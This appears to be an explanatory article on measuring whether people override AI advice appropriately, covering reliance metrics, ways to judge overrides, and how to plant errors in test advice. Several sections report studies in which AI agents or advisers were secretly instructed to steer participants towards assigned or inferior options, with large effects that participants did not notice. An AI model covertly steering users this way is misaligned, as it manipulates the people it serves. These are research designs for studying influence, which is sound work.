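# Measuring whether people override AI advice at the right moments

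## Accepting and overriding AI advice

In lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice, AI systems now give advice on individual cases and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a loan officer sees an application with a recommendation to grant or refuse it, and a doctor sees a scan with a suggested diagnosis. Researchers and policymakers often defend this arrangement by arguing that AI systems make mistakes and a person can correct them. That only works if people can tell which advice is wrong. Otherwise, they may accept all of it and correct nothing, or reject good advice along with the bad.

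AI advice here means any answer or recommendation from an AI system that a person may accept or reject before making a final decision. An override is a final decision that differs from the advice.

### The four outcomes

The advice may be right or wrong, and the person may accept or override it, so each decision has one of four outcomes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, build their whole analysis on them:

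- A person accepts right advice, and the decision is right.
- A person overrides right advice. This is a needless override, and in a yes/no decision it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.
- A person accepts wrong advice, and the AI's error goes through.
- A person overrides wrong advice. This is a justified override. In a yes/no decision it always produces the right answer, because only one other answer remains. With more options a person can reject one wrong answer and choose another, which makes it a failed override.

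Over-reliance means accepting advice that the person should have overridden, and under-reliance means overriding or ignoring advice that they should have accepted. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors in each case. These definitions assume that somebody knows the right answer. When outcomes are uncertain, a bad result does not prove that the advice was bad, and judging whether an override was justified requires an additional standard.

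For yes/no decisions the four outcomes lead to a simple sum. Every justified override adds one right answer to what the AI would have scored by itself, and every needless override takes one away:

final score = AI's score + justified overrides − needless overrides

A person improves on the AI only if more than half of their overrides are justified. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions. Justified overrides made up 9.7% of all decisions and needless ones 20.8%, so final accuracy was 63.9%, about 11 points lower than if participants had accepted every piece of advice. The study paid a fixed fee and excluded professional car dealers, so experts with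 something at stake might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume by default that human review improves decisions.

### Misuse, disuse and advice between people

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley wrote about automation in general and distinguished misuse, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Misuse can lead people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the underlying condition is.

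*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. After the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

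*Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews a second line of research, on advice between people. In the standard experiment, called the judge-advisor system, a "judge" answers a question, receives an advisor's answer, and then answers again. *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) used this design and found that people gave their own opinion more weight than the advisor's, and that more knowledgeable people discounted the advice more heavily. A person who sticks to their own answer against an AI system therefore need not have any special dislike of machines.

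Much of the earlier work on AI advice asked how to get people to follow more of it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this goal suited a time when researchers often assumed the advice was perfect. When advice is imperfect, getting people to accept more of it across the board also leads them to accept more errors. They adopted the two-step experiment from judge-advisor research, in which people answer before and after seeing the advice, because without the first answer an observer cannot tell whether a person recognised good advice or already had the same answer.

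### Four reviewers and 100 cases

The following example shows how good judgement differs from behaviour that only resembles it. Four reviewers, A, B, C and D, each decide the same 100 yes/no cases with the same AI advice, which is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Each reviewer first answers without seeing the advice (the first judgement), then sees the advice and gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance it reviewed.

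All four reviewers make the same first judgements. They disagree with the AI in 16 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, so they are right in those 16. They also disagree with it in 20 of the 80 cases where it is right, so they are right in the other 60. Working alone, each reviewer would score 16 + 60 = 76 out of 100, and the AI would score 80.

The four reviewers differ in how they handle the 36 cases where the first judgement disagrees with the AI's advice. The first judgement was right in 16 of these cases and wrong in 20. A always yields to the AI. B yields in a random half of each group. C keeps the first judgement in 12 of the 16 cases where it was right and in 8 of the 20 where it was wrong. D never yields. When the first judgement matches the advice, all four confirm it.

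| Reviewer | Right advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always yields | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B, yields at random | 70 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 78 |
| C, chooses | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84 |
| D, never yields | 60 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 76 |

Only C scores higher than the AI. C overrides it 20 times, 12 of them correctly and 8 wrongly, for a net gain of four. C still falls far short of 96, the score of a reviewer who settled all 36 disagreements correctly. The last four points are out of reach here because in four cases the first judgement and the AI make the same error, so nothing prompts a second look.

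B's score is exactly halfway between A's and D's, as expected from tossing a coin to choose between two policies. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the AI's errors have no pattern a person can detect, the person does best by always following the AI when it is better than them on average, and never following it when it is worse. A's policy is therefore the sensible one for a reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad, and occasionally overriding the AI to show independence only lowers the score.

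C can tell to some extent whether the first judgement was right, keeping it in 75% of the disagreements where it was right and 40% of those where it was wrong. Researchers call this ability discrimination. They distinguish it from a person's threshold, which is how much doubt the person needs before overriding advice. Two common ratios, relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, describe only how people act in the disagreements.

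### Why stated trust is a poor guide

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which makes it different from reliance, a behaviour. Trust, in their definition, is roughly the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore the easiest way to study reliance, but it doesn't measure reliance itself.

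People can rely on advice from someone they don't trust, and they can also reject advice from someone they do. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank advisor but still follows the advice as the best option available. The client might also trust the advisor in general but decide that a specific piece of advice is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is "neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance" when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision.

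People's stated trust in AI does not always match how much they rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which draws on interviews and on sessions where students thought aloud, students distrusted AI systems for their hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily anyway. Such a study can show that this pattern exists, but it is poor evidence of how common it is. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and how often participants agreed with the AI, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Oddly, it also reports negative correlations within each of its three experimental groups, two of them statistically significant, so the pooled figure deserves some caution.

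Trust questionnaires can pick out the wrong people as careless monitors of automation. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

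### Why agreement with the AI rewards deference

Agreement is a behaviour and is easy to count. Eight of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report how often people's decisions matched the advice. In the example, A agrees with the AI in 100 cases, B in 82, C in 80 and D in 64. By this measure, A is the best reviewer and C is third, just behind B, who tosses a coin. B and C differ by only two cases in agreement but by six in final score, because the score depends on which advice they accept.

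People can follow an AI's advice at the same rate and end up with very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI system with 66.7% accuracy whose advice people follow 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong advice and 33.3% if they override only correct advice. If they followed the same AI 80% of the time, their accuracy could fall anywhere from 46.7% to 86.7%.

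Sixteen of the 22 reviewed studies count right final decisions, but this only partly measures whether people override AI advice at the right moments. When the AI is usually right, people can raise their score just by deferring more, as Mishra and colleagues observed. Their plainest display gave only the AI's overall verdict on the car's price, while the fullest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% with the plainest display and 66.9% with the fullest. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

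That second change is less certain than the first, because the differences in catching errors across all four displays could have been due to chance. But a narrower comparison supports it. Showing the separate verdicts reduced justified overrides from 41.9% to 35.8% of the cases with wrong advice, a statistically significant drop. A designer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the fuller display improved participants' judgement, when it had mostly made them more likely to accept the advice.

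Employers face a simpler form of this problem when they test job candidates who can use an AI assistant. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that a candidate who pastes in the task and returns the AI's reply may score as well as a skilled user, in which case the score measures the AI. Reviewer A, like that candidate, contributed none of the 80 points A scored, which was the second-best result of the four.

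### Why a count of caught errors rewards suspicion

If the purpose of human review is to catch the AI's mistakes, it seems natural to count the mistakes people catch. On this count D comes first with 16, followed by C with 12, B with 8 and A with none. Yet D has the lowest final score, 76, which is precisely what any of the four would score without the AI. D caught those 16 errors without weighing the advice at all: they are the cases where D's first judgement happened to be right and the AI's answer wrong. The same stubbornness produced 20 needless overrides, which a count of caught errors leaves out. An auditor who tested the reviewers only on wrong advice would give D the highest mark. (The final score treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly; where a missed error does much more harm than a needless override, D's record looks better.)

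This matters most when somebody is trying to reduce over-reliance, because making people readier to override all advice can look like success. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment with 400 people that shows how. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from a language model and answered again. On the logic questions, half the advice was right and half wrong. Some participants saw the advice with a fixed reminder to verify it, some with the model's less certain words highlighted, and some as an argument that left them to work out the recommended answer.

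On the logic questions, both highlighting and leaving the answer unstated made people significantly more likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. People in both groups also followed correct advice less often, although that drop was too small to rule out chance. The plain reminder did better on these questions, reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance, but two questions per person are weak evidence for recommending it. On the jar task, none of the three improved appropriate reliance. Leaving the answer unstated made people resist bad estimates more often, but they also ignored more good estimates by the strictest measure, which counted any movement towards the advice as reliance.

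## Deciding which overrides were justified

An evaluator can judge whether an override was justified or needless by how the case turned out, by the information the person had at the time, or by what a panel of experts would have done. The same override can be justified by one standard but not by another, so the evaluator should choose a standard before seeing the results.

### How the case turned out

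Suppose an AI system finds no fracture in a wrist X-ray, a doctor overrides it and puts the wrist in a cast, and a scan a week later shows a break. Judged by outcome, the override was justified because the advice was wrong. Experiments on reliance typically use this standard, which suits them because the experimenter knows every right answer beforehand.

In live work, the decision itself can determine whether anyone sees the outcome. If a loan officer refuses an applicant whom the AI recommended, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. The lender's records then allow a check only on overrides where the officer lent against the advice. Luck also makes outcomes an unreliable test of the advice. About one in ten applicants with a 10% risk of default will default, though the advice to lend may have been sound every time.

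### What the person had to go on

Under the information standard, an override is justified if the person had good reason, at the time, to think their own answer was more likely to be right than the AI's. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of yes/no cases, and a reviewer occasionally overrides it to avoid looking like a rubber stamp. If the reviewer has no other information about which answers are wrong, each override has a 5% chance of being right. In 20 overrides, the reviewer can expect to correct one error and spoil 19 right answers. That one correction is justified if judged by its outcome, but not under the information standard, because the reviewer had no better reason for it than for the other 19 overrides.

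A specific reason to doubt the advice can justify an override if it is strong enough. This AI gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases. Suppose the reviewer notices that two dates in a file don't match, and that such a mismatch appears in 30 of the 50 cases with wrong advice but only 19 of the 950 with right advice. The advice is then wrong in 30 of the 49 cases with a mismatch, or 61%, so the reviewer should override it in all 49, even though 19 of those overrides will be mistakes. If the mismatch appeared in 95 of the 950 instead, the advice would be wrong in only 30 of 125 such cases, or 24%, and the reviewer should accept it. Because right advice outnumbers wrong by 19 to 1 at 95% reliability, a clue justifies an override only if it is more than 19 times as common in cases with wrong advice as in cases with right advice. This assumes that accepting wrong advice is as harmful as overriding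 right advice.

A reviewer's disagreement is also evidence that the AI is wrong, but often weak evidence. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the reviewer alone is right 76% of the time, and their errors are independent, then in 1,000 cases the reviewer will, on average, be right against the AI 38 times and wrong against it 228 times.

Judging the four reviewers by the two standards produces very different results. In their 36 disagreements with the AI, the first judgement was right 16 times and the AI was right 20 times, so a reviewer who knows only that they disagree should accept the AI's advice. B tossed a coin and D always overrode the AI, and neither had a reason tied to the case. C's 20 overrides were right 60% of the time. If a real clue in the file prompted each of them, all 20 were sound decisions, including the eight that were wrong.

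| Reviewer | Overrides | Justified by outcome | Justified by information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always yields | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, yields at random | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| C, chooses | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| D, never yields | 36 | 16 | 0 |

Judging overrides by outcome alone can even lead an evaluator to misidentify the fault. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people with AI advice did better than people working alone but worse than the AI. That pattern suggests they relied on the AI too little. Yet when researchers sorted the mistakes by outcome, they traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance by the usual definition. B's record shows the same contradiction. Of B's 22 wrong answers, 12 came from accepting wrong advice and 10 from overriding right advice, so over-reliance looks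 like the bigger problem, even though B would gain two points by accepting everything.

Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition doesn't separate two problems. A person may misjudge how often the AI is right, and telling them its accuracy might fix that. Or they may know its accuracy and still choose badly in a particular case, which calls for better incentives, a better display or something that makes them stop and think. Judging each choice only as right or wrong also gives all mistakes the same weight, although choosing wrongly between two almost equally likely answers loses very little on average. Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information.

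Judging an override by the information the person had is difficult because the evaluator needs to know what the person saw and how often such clues accompany wrong advice. Nobody has that figure for an unusual case, and a person who overrode on a whim can usually think of a respectable reason afterwards. The problem shrinks over many cases, because people with good reasons will tend to have more of their overrides turn out right. It therefore seems sensible to score a long run of decisions by outcomes, and to judge a single decision by the information the person had.

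### Errors a person can learn to spot

Whether a reviewer can have a specific reason to override the AI depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no identifiable pattern, from systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise. If all the errors are random, selective overriding cannot work. They cite an example from automation research in which the automation is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, so it is appropriate to always rely on the automation.

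Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 loan applications, and 30 of them fall among the 60 applicants with seasonal income. Its advice is right for half of those 60 applicants and about 98% of the other 940. A loan officer who has noticed this, and who would get 45 of the 60 right alone, can decide those cases without the AI and accept its advice on the rest. This raises the number of correct decisions from 950 to 965. An officer who spread the same 60 overrides evenly over all the applications would lose far more correct decisions than they gained.

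An error counts as "random" here only if nothing in the file, and nothing the person knows, reveals it. An error that follows no pattern can still be easy to catch if the person can check the answer directly, as with a sum. A reviewer who accepts a truly random error has made no mistake by the information standard, though a count by outcome will record over-reliance. An evaluator who fills a test with such errors will learn very little about the people taking it.

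Schemmer and colleagues note that people have a responsibility for oversight in high-stakes decisions, so one could judge their reliance on AI by ethical standards as well as by performance.

### What a panel of experts would have done

When the outcome never becomes known, or comes too late to be useful, an evaluator can ask experts to judge the override. Hospitals do this when specialists review alerts doctors have overridden. For example, if an AI advises sending a patient home but the doctor admits the patient, five specialists might read the file separately. If all five would have admitted the patient, the override was justified.

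If a five-member panel splits three to two on a case, the evaluator could go with the majority, but that hides how close the vote was. The panel could talk until it agrees, though the most senior member might simply prevail. Dropping contested cases leaves only those with a clear answer, but it also removes the hard decisions, where review probably matters most, and so makes both the reviewer and the AI look better than they are. A reasonable compromise is to score the clear cases as right or wrong and report the split ones separately, accepting either answer. The evaluator should choose the rule before the panel meets.

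Another way to avoid a forced verdict is to grade the decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scored the quality of clinicians' decisions on a scale with several levels. The researchers withheld the AI's advice on one randomly chosen case per clinician. To estimate the scores clinicians would have earned by always following the AI, they sampled the unaided decisions that agreed with it. This estimate is the equivalent of reviewer A's 80 points when decisions have more than two grades of quality.

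Experts' judgments can also change over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, criticise the assumption that scientists' evaluations of early research ideas form a fixed gold standard. They studied new hypotheses, which are harder to judge than most medical files, but a study in any field can easily check for drift by giving its panel some of the same cases again a few weeks later and counting how many verdicts change.

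The experts should also give their answers before they see the AI's advice. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the prices swayed their valuations as much as they swayed those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Experts who have read the AI's recommendation may be just as influenced by it as the person under review, and just as unaware of that influence.

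### Abstaining and asking for a second opinion

A reviewer who is unsure whether to accept or override can also decline to decide or ask somebody else, and sometimes that is the best response. In the example of the mismatched dates, the AI was wrong in 30 of the 125 files with the weaker version of the clue. Accepting all 125 recommendations would therefore produce 30 errors, and overriding them all would produce 95. If the reviewer instead sent all the files to a colleague who got 115 of them right, there would be 10 errors. That is 20 fewer than accepting, or about six consultations for each error avoided. The weaker clue didn't justify an override, but it may have justified asking the colleague, depending on how much time and money a consultation takes and how much harm an error does.

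If the evaluator's form allows only acceptances and overrides, cases that the reviewer refers for a second opinion are recorded as one or the other, which distorts both counts. Referrals need a separate count and a limit, because a reviewer who refers every case avoids mistakes only by contributing nothing. The evaluator should therefore report how many cases the reviewer referred alongside how well they did on the rest. A referral can be scored by outcome only once the second opinion is in and somebody knows whether it was right. People may also be reluctant to abstain even when they can, and some experiments have tested how willing they are to say "I don't know".

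### Judgement calls with no single right answer

Everything so far assumes that one answer is better than the other, which isn't true in much professional work. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that a scientific question rarely determines a unique analysis. When several analyses are defensible, researchers' prior beliefs can influence which ones they try, how they interpret the evidence along the way, and which result they report.

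*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a common assumption that the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what.

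Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. They received observational data and had to recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of roughly 3–4%. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces Anthropic's description of the five decisions they faced, each with two defensible options:

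| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Each farm equally |
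| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

For each decision by each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side, but also to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

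On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip had picked that option, so people who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other one. If nobody chose an option because the agent favoured the other one, about 72% of these decisions would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently.

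The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. But an agent could still affect the recommendation indirectly, by influencing what analysts measure and how they compare it. In an exploratory analysis, the four analytical leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

Many participants may have had no opinion to defend. The agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But taking a side first protected participants only modestly. Those who had done so still switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side, according to KIberblick, and Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's disagreement raised switching by 53 points.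 Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

### What the participants said about their reasons

Afterwards the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No participant suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and those who had followed it every time were as confident as the rest.

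The participants were not necessarily deceiving themselves. Someone who adopts a good argument they heard can fairly give it as their reason, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Still, the agent could have made an equally presentable case for the other option, and most participants would then have chosen it. An evaluator who read only their justifications would have found sensible professional reasoning and little sign of the AI's influence. This is a serious problem for anyone applying the information standard after the fact. A written reason is much better evidence if the person recorded it before seeing the advice.

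### Influence without error

Choosing the agent's lean by coin flip is a good way to measure influence. It makes the agent's preference unrelated to the merits of the options and to the participant's own taste, so any tendency to match that preference must come from the agent. This method cannot measure error, because both options were defensible. Following the agent was therefore not over-reliance, and going against it was neither a justified override nor a needless one. By the information standard, an analyst with no view of their own loses nothing by taking the suggestion when both options are equally sound.

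The harm appears when many analysts use the same system. KIberblick reports that an agent not told to favor a side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts elsewhere defer as readily, a hundred studies could agree because they all followed one model's habitual choices, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none. It is uncertain how readily they would defer, because the agent in the trial was told to promote one side, everyone did the same task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to farming. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views on whether to measure yield by cost or by hectare.

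Errors can fall even as the AI's influence grows. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses that people did without AI, against 6% of those with it. If the two groups were comparable, the agent that settled most of the judgement calls also prevented many plain mistakes. However, delegating more is not always safer. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's work.

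To measure error, an experimenter needs an option that is known to be worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes such an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. Before and after consulting an AI adviser, 233 participants rated four options in everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. The researchers had designed one option to be best and three to be inferior. One adviser was neutral, and two had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. Those two raised the odds of participants preferring the promoted option by a factor of roughly five to eight, and each shift towards it was a shift towards a worse choice. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called one of these two advisers helpful and 79% the other.

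## Planting errors in the advice

To find out whether people catch wrong advice, an experimenter needs cases with known answers, some paired with right advice and some with wrong. Waiting for an AI system to make mistakes on its own takes a long time. A tool that is right 98% of the time makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and somebody would still have to find them. Experimenters therefore plant errors, which means they include wrong advice on purpose.

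### Building the test set

Suppose an insurer wants to test its claims handlers on 100 old claims, with AI advice that is wrong on 20 of them. It could build the test as follows:

1. Choose claims with a settled right answer, and have specialists confirm it without seeing any AI advice.
2. Ask a few handlers who will not take the test to decide the claims alone. Their answers show how hard each claim is and which right answers surprise people.
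3. Write two versions of the advice for every claim, one right and one wrong, with the same length, tone and stated confidence.
4. Have somebody else check both versions. If a planted "error" is in fact defensible, the test will penalise people for sensibly accepting it.
5. Make several forms of the test, so that each claim carries wrong advice for some handlers and right advice for others.
6. Shuffle the order of the claims.
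7. Try the test on a few people, ask what they noticed, and settle the final set before the main study starts.

### Where the wrong advice comes from

The most realistic errors are those a model makes on its own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors interviewed simulated patients in 260 consultations, 140 of them with help from a diagnostic AI system. The AI was wrong in 51 of those 140. The researchers also ran it during the unassisted consultations but hid its suggestions from the doctors. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Without the hidden run, the whole 55.8% would have looked like over-reliance. The 17-point difference could have been due to chance.

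Experimenters who use an AI's real mistakes have little control over what goes wrong or how badly, and the mistakes probably cluster on hard cases. They also become outdated quickly, because a new version of the model may make different ones. Sampling from a large stock of real advice restores some control, because experimenters can then set the share of wrong advice while keeping the kinds of error the model actually makes.

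Experts can instead write the errors themselves, which lets them choose the type, size and position of each one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to generate 15 fictional breast-imaging reports with estimates of cancer risk. Two radiologists checked every case. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

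Experts plant the mistakes they can imagine, which may not be the ones a model makes. To avoid this, Peh and colleagues copy types of error that are common in machine-written summaries according to published studies, such as omissions and unsupported additions. Editing can also make an error too easy to detect. If the experimenter changes a diagnosis but leaves the explanation for the original one, a reader can spot the contradiction without knowing any medicine.

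A third method is to secretly instruct the model to give a wrong answer, as Shaw and Nave did. This takes little work, and the model can defend its answer when a participant asks questions, which isn't possible with a prewritten error. But it may defend the answer more persistently than it would defend a genuine mistake, or it may refuse the instruction. When Peh and colleagues told a current model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the secret instruction. The agent in the farming trial had an easier instruction to follow because it only had to favour one of two defensible options.

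Peh and colleagues now let the model reply normally and then use code to insert the error. This guarantees that the error is there, but participants who can still consult the AI may use it to find the error. When their model was given a draft with errors and its source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs.

The experimenter also needs to record who saw the wrong advice, because participants who never looked at it cannot have caught its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult a language model on six fictional cases. For half the physicians, the model's suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

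### How plausible, detectable and serious the errors are

Undetectable errors are no use in a test, and catching an error that everybody notices shows little more than attention. The pilot should show which errors fall in between, but this depends on who takes the test. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked radiology residents to rate their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The median rating for wrong estimates was 1 among advanced residents and 3 among those early in their training, who found the same errors more believable.

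A mistake can be plausible and still easy to detect, such as a wrong date in a contract summary, which anyone can check against the contract. Plausible mistakes can still lower people's opinion of the AI. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated the AI at around 70 when it missed people who were barely visible, compared with 95 when it missed nobody. A planted error may therefore affect how participants treat later advice, even if they find the mistake excusable.

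Peh and colleagues count an error as serious only if it meets several conditions, including that the recipient would act wrongly on it or the organisation would suffer harm or embarrassment, and that a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. The second condition suits a hiring test but seems too strict for testing oversight, because competent people also make some dangerous mistakes.

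Severity should also vary independently of how visible the error is. If the most dangerous errors also involve the biggest numbers, people may seem to be responding to danger when they are only noticing big numbers. Comparing a tenfold overdose of a harmless vitamin with a tenfold overdose of a heart drug is fairer, because both doses are wrong by the same factor.

An AI can make an error in its reasoning and still recommend the right option. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The system sometimes miscalculated a vehicle's performance but still recommended the better one. Participants had to both choose a vehicle and report whether the information was accurate, so they could accept the advice and still flag the mistake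 behind it, which a count of overrides alone would have missed.

### Right and wrong advice on the same case

If wrong advice always falls on the same cases, a low catch rate may only mean that those cases are hard. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving each case right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues made two forms of their test, switching whether the advice was right or wrong for every case, and randomly divided 20 residents between them. The residents recommended the right management in 84.0% of cases with right advice and 67.3% with wrong advice. Differences between the cases cannot easily explain that gap, because both figures cover the same 15 cases. However, no group worked without the AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from right advice helping residents and how much from wrong advice misleading them.

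With 100 claims and 20% wrong advice, the insurer would need five forms, each giving wrong advice on a different 20 claims. Every claim would then have wrong advice on one form and right advice on the other four. The four reviewers in the running example all saw the same 20 errors, so it is fair to compare them with each other, but their catch rates may partly reflect how hard those 20 cases were.

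### Right advice that looks wrong

Suppose all 20 wrong recommendations look odd and all 80 right ones look ordinary. A handler who overrides anything odd scores 100 without checking any files. If 20 of the right recommendations look just as odd, that handler corrects 20 errors but spoils 20 right answers, and scores 80, the same as the AI alone. To do better, the handler has to find out which of the odd recommendations are wrong. For this reason, Peh and colleagues place true but surprising statements beside their planted errors.

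The pilot supplies this kind of advice in the form of right answers to questions that most people working alone got wrong. In the running example, the 20 cases where right advice contradicted the reviewers' first judgement serve this purpose, and all of D's needless overrides occurred in them.

A test in which all the advice is wrong has no such safeguard, and some experiments on payment have used one. Suppose that before a training course, handlers override 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, and that afterwards they override 60% of wrong advice. They may have learned to pick out errors, or they may just have become more suspicious:

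| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Score out of 100 | Result on an all-wrong test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 40% | 10% | 80 | 40% |
| After, if they choose better | 60% | 10% | 84 | 60% |
| After, if they distrust everything more | 60% | 30% | 68 | 60% |

The test with only wrong advice shows the same improvement in both cases, though in one of them the course led to 12 fewer right decisions in every 100. Researchers can notice this problem if they include even a few cases with right advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a test with errors in three of five AI-assisted writing projects. The other two had none, so the researchers could also count how often people doubted correct advice.

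### How many errors a test needs

With three planted errors, one more catch moves a person's catch rate by 33 points. With five, it moves the rate by 20. The table shows how uncertain a rate of 60% is for tests of different lengths, using the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples:

| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
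| 5 | 3 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

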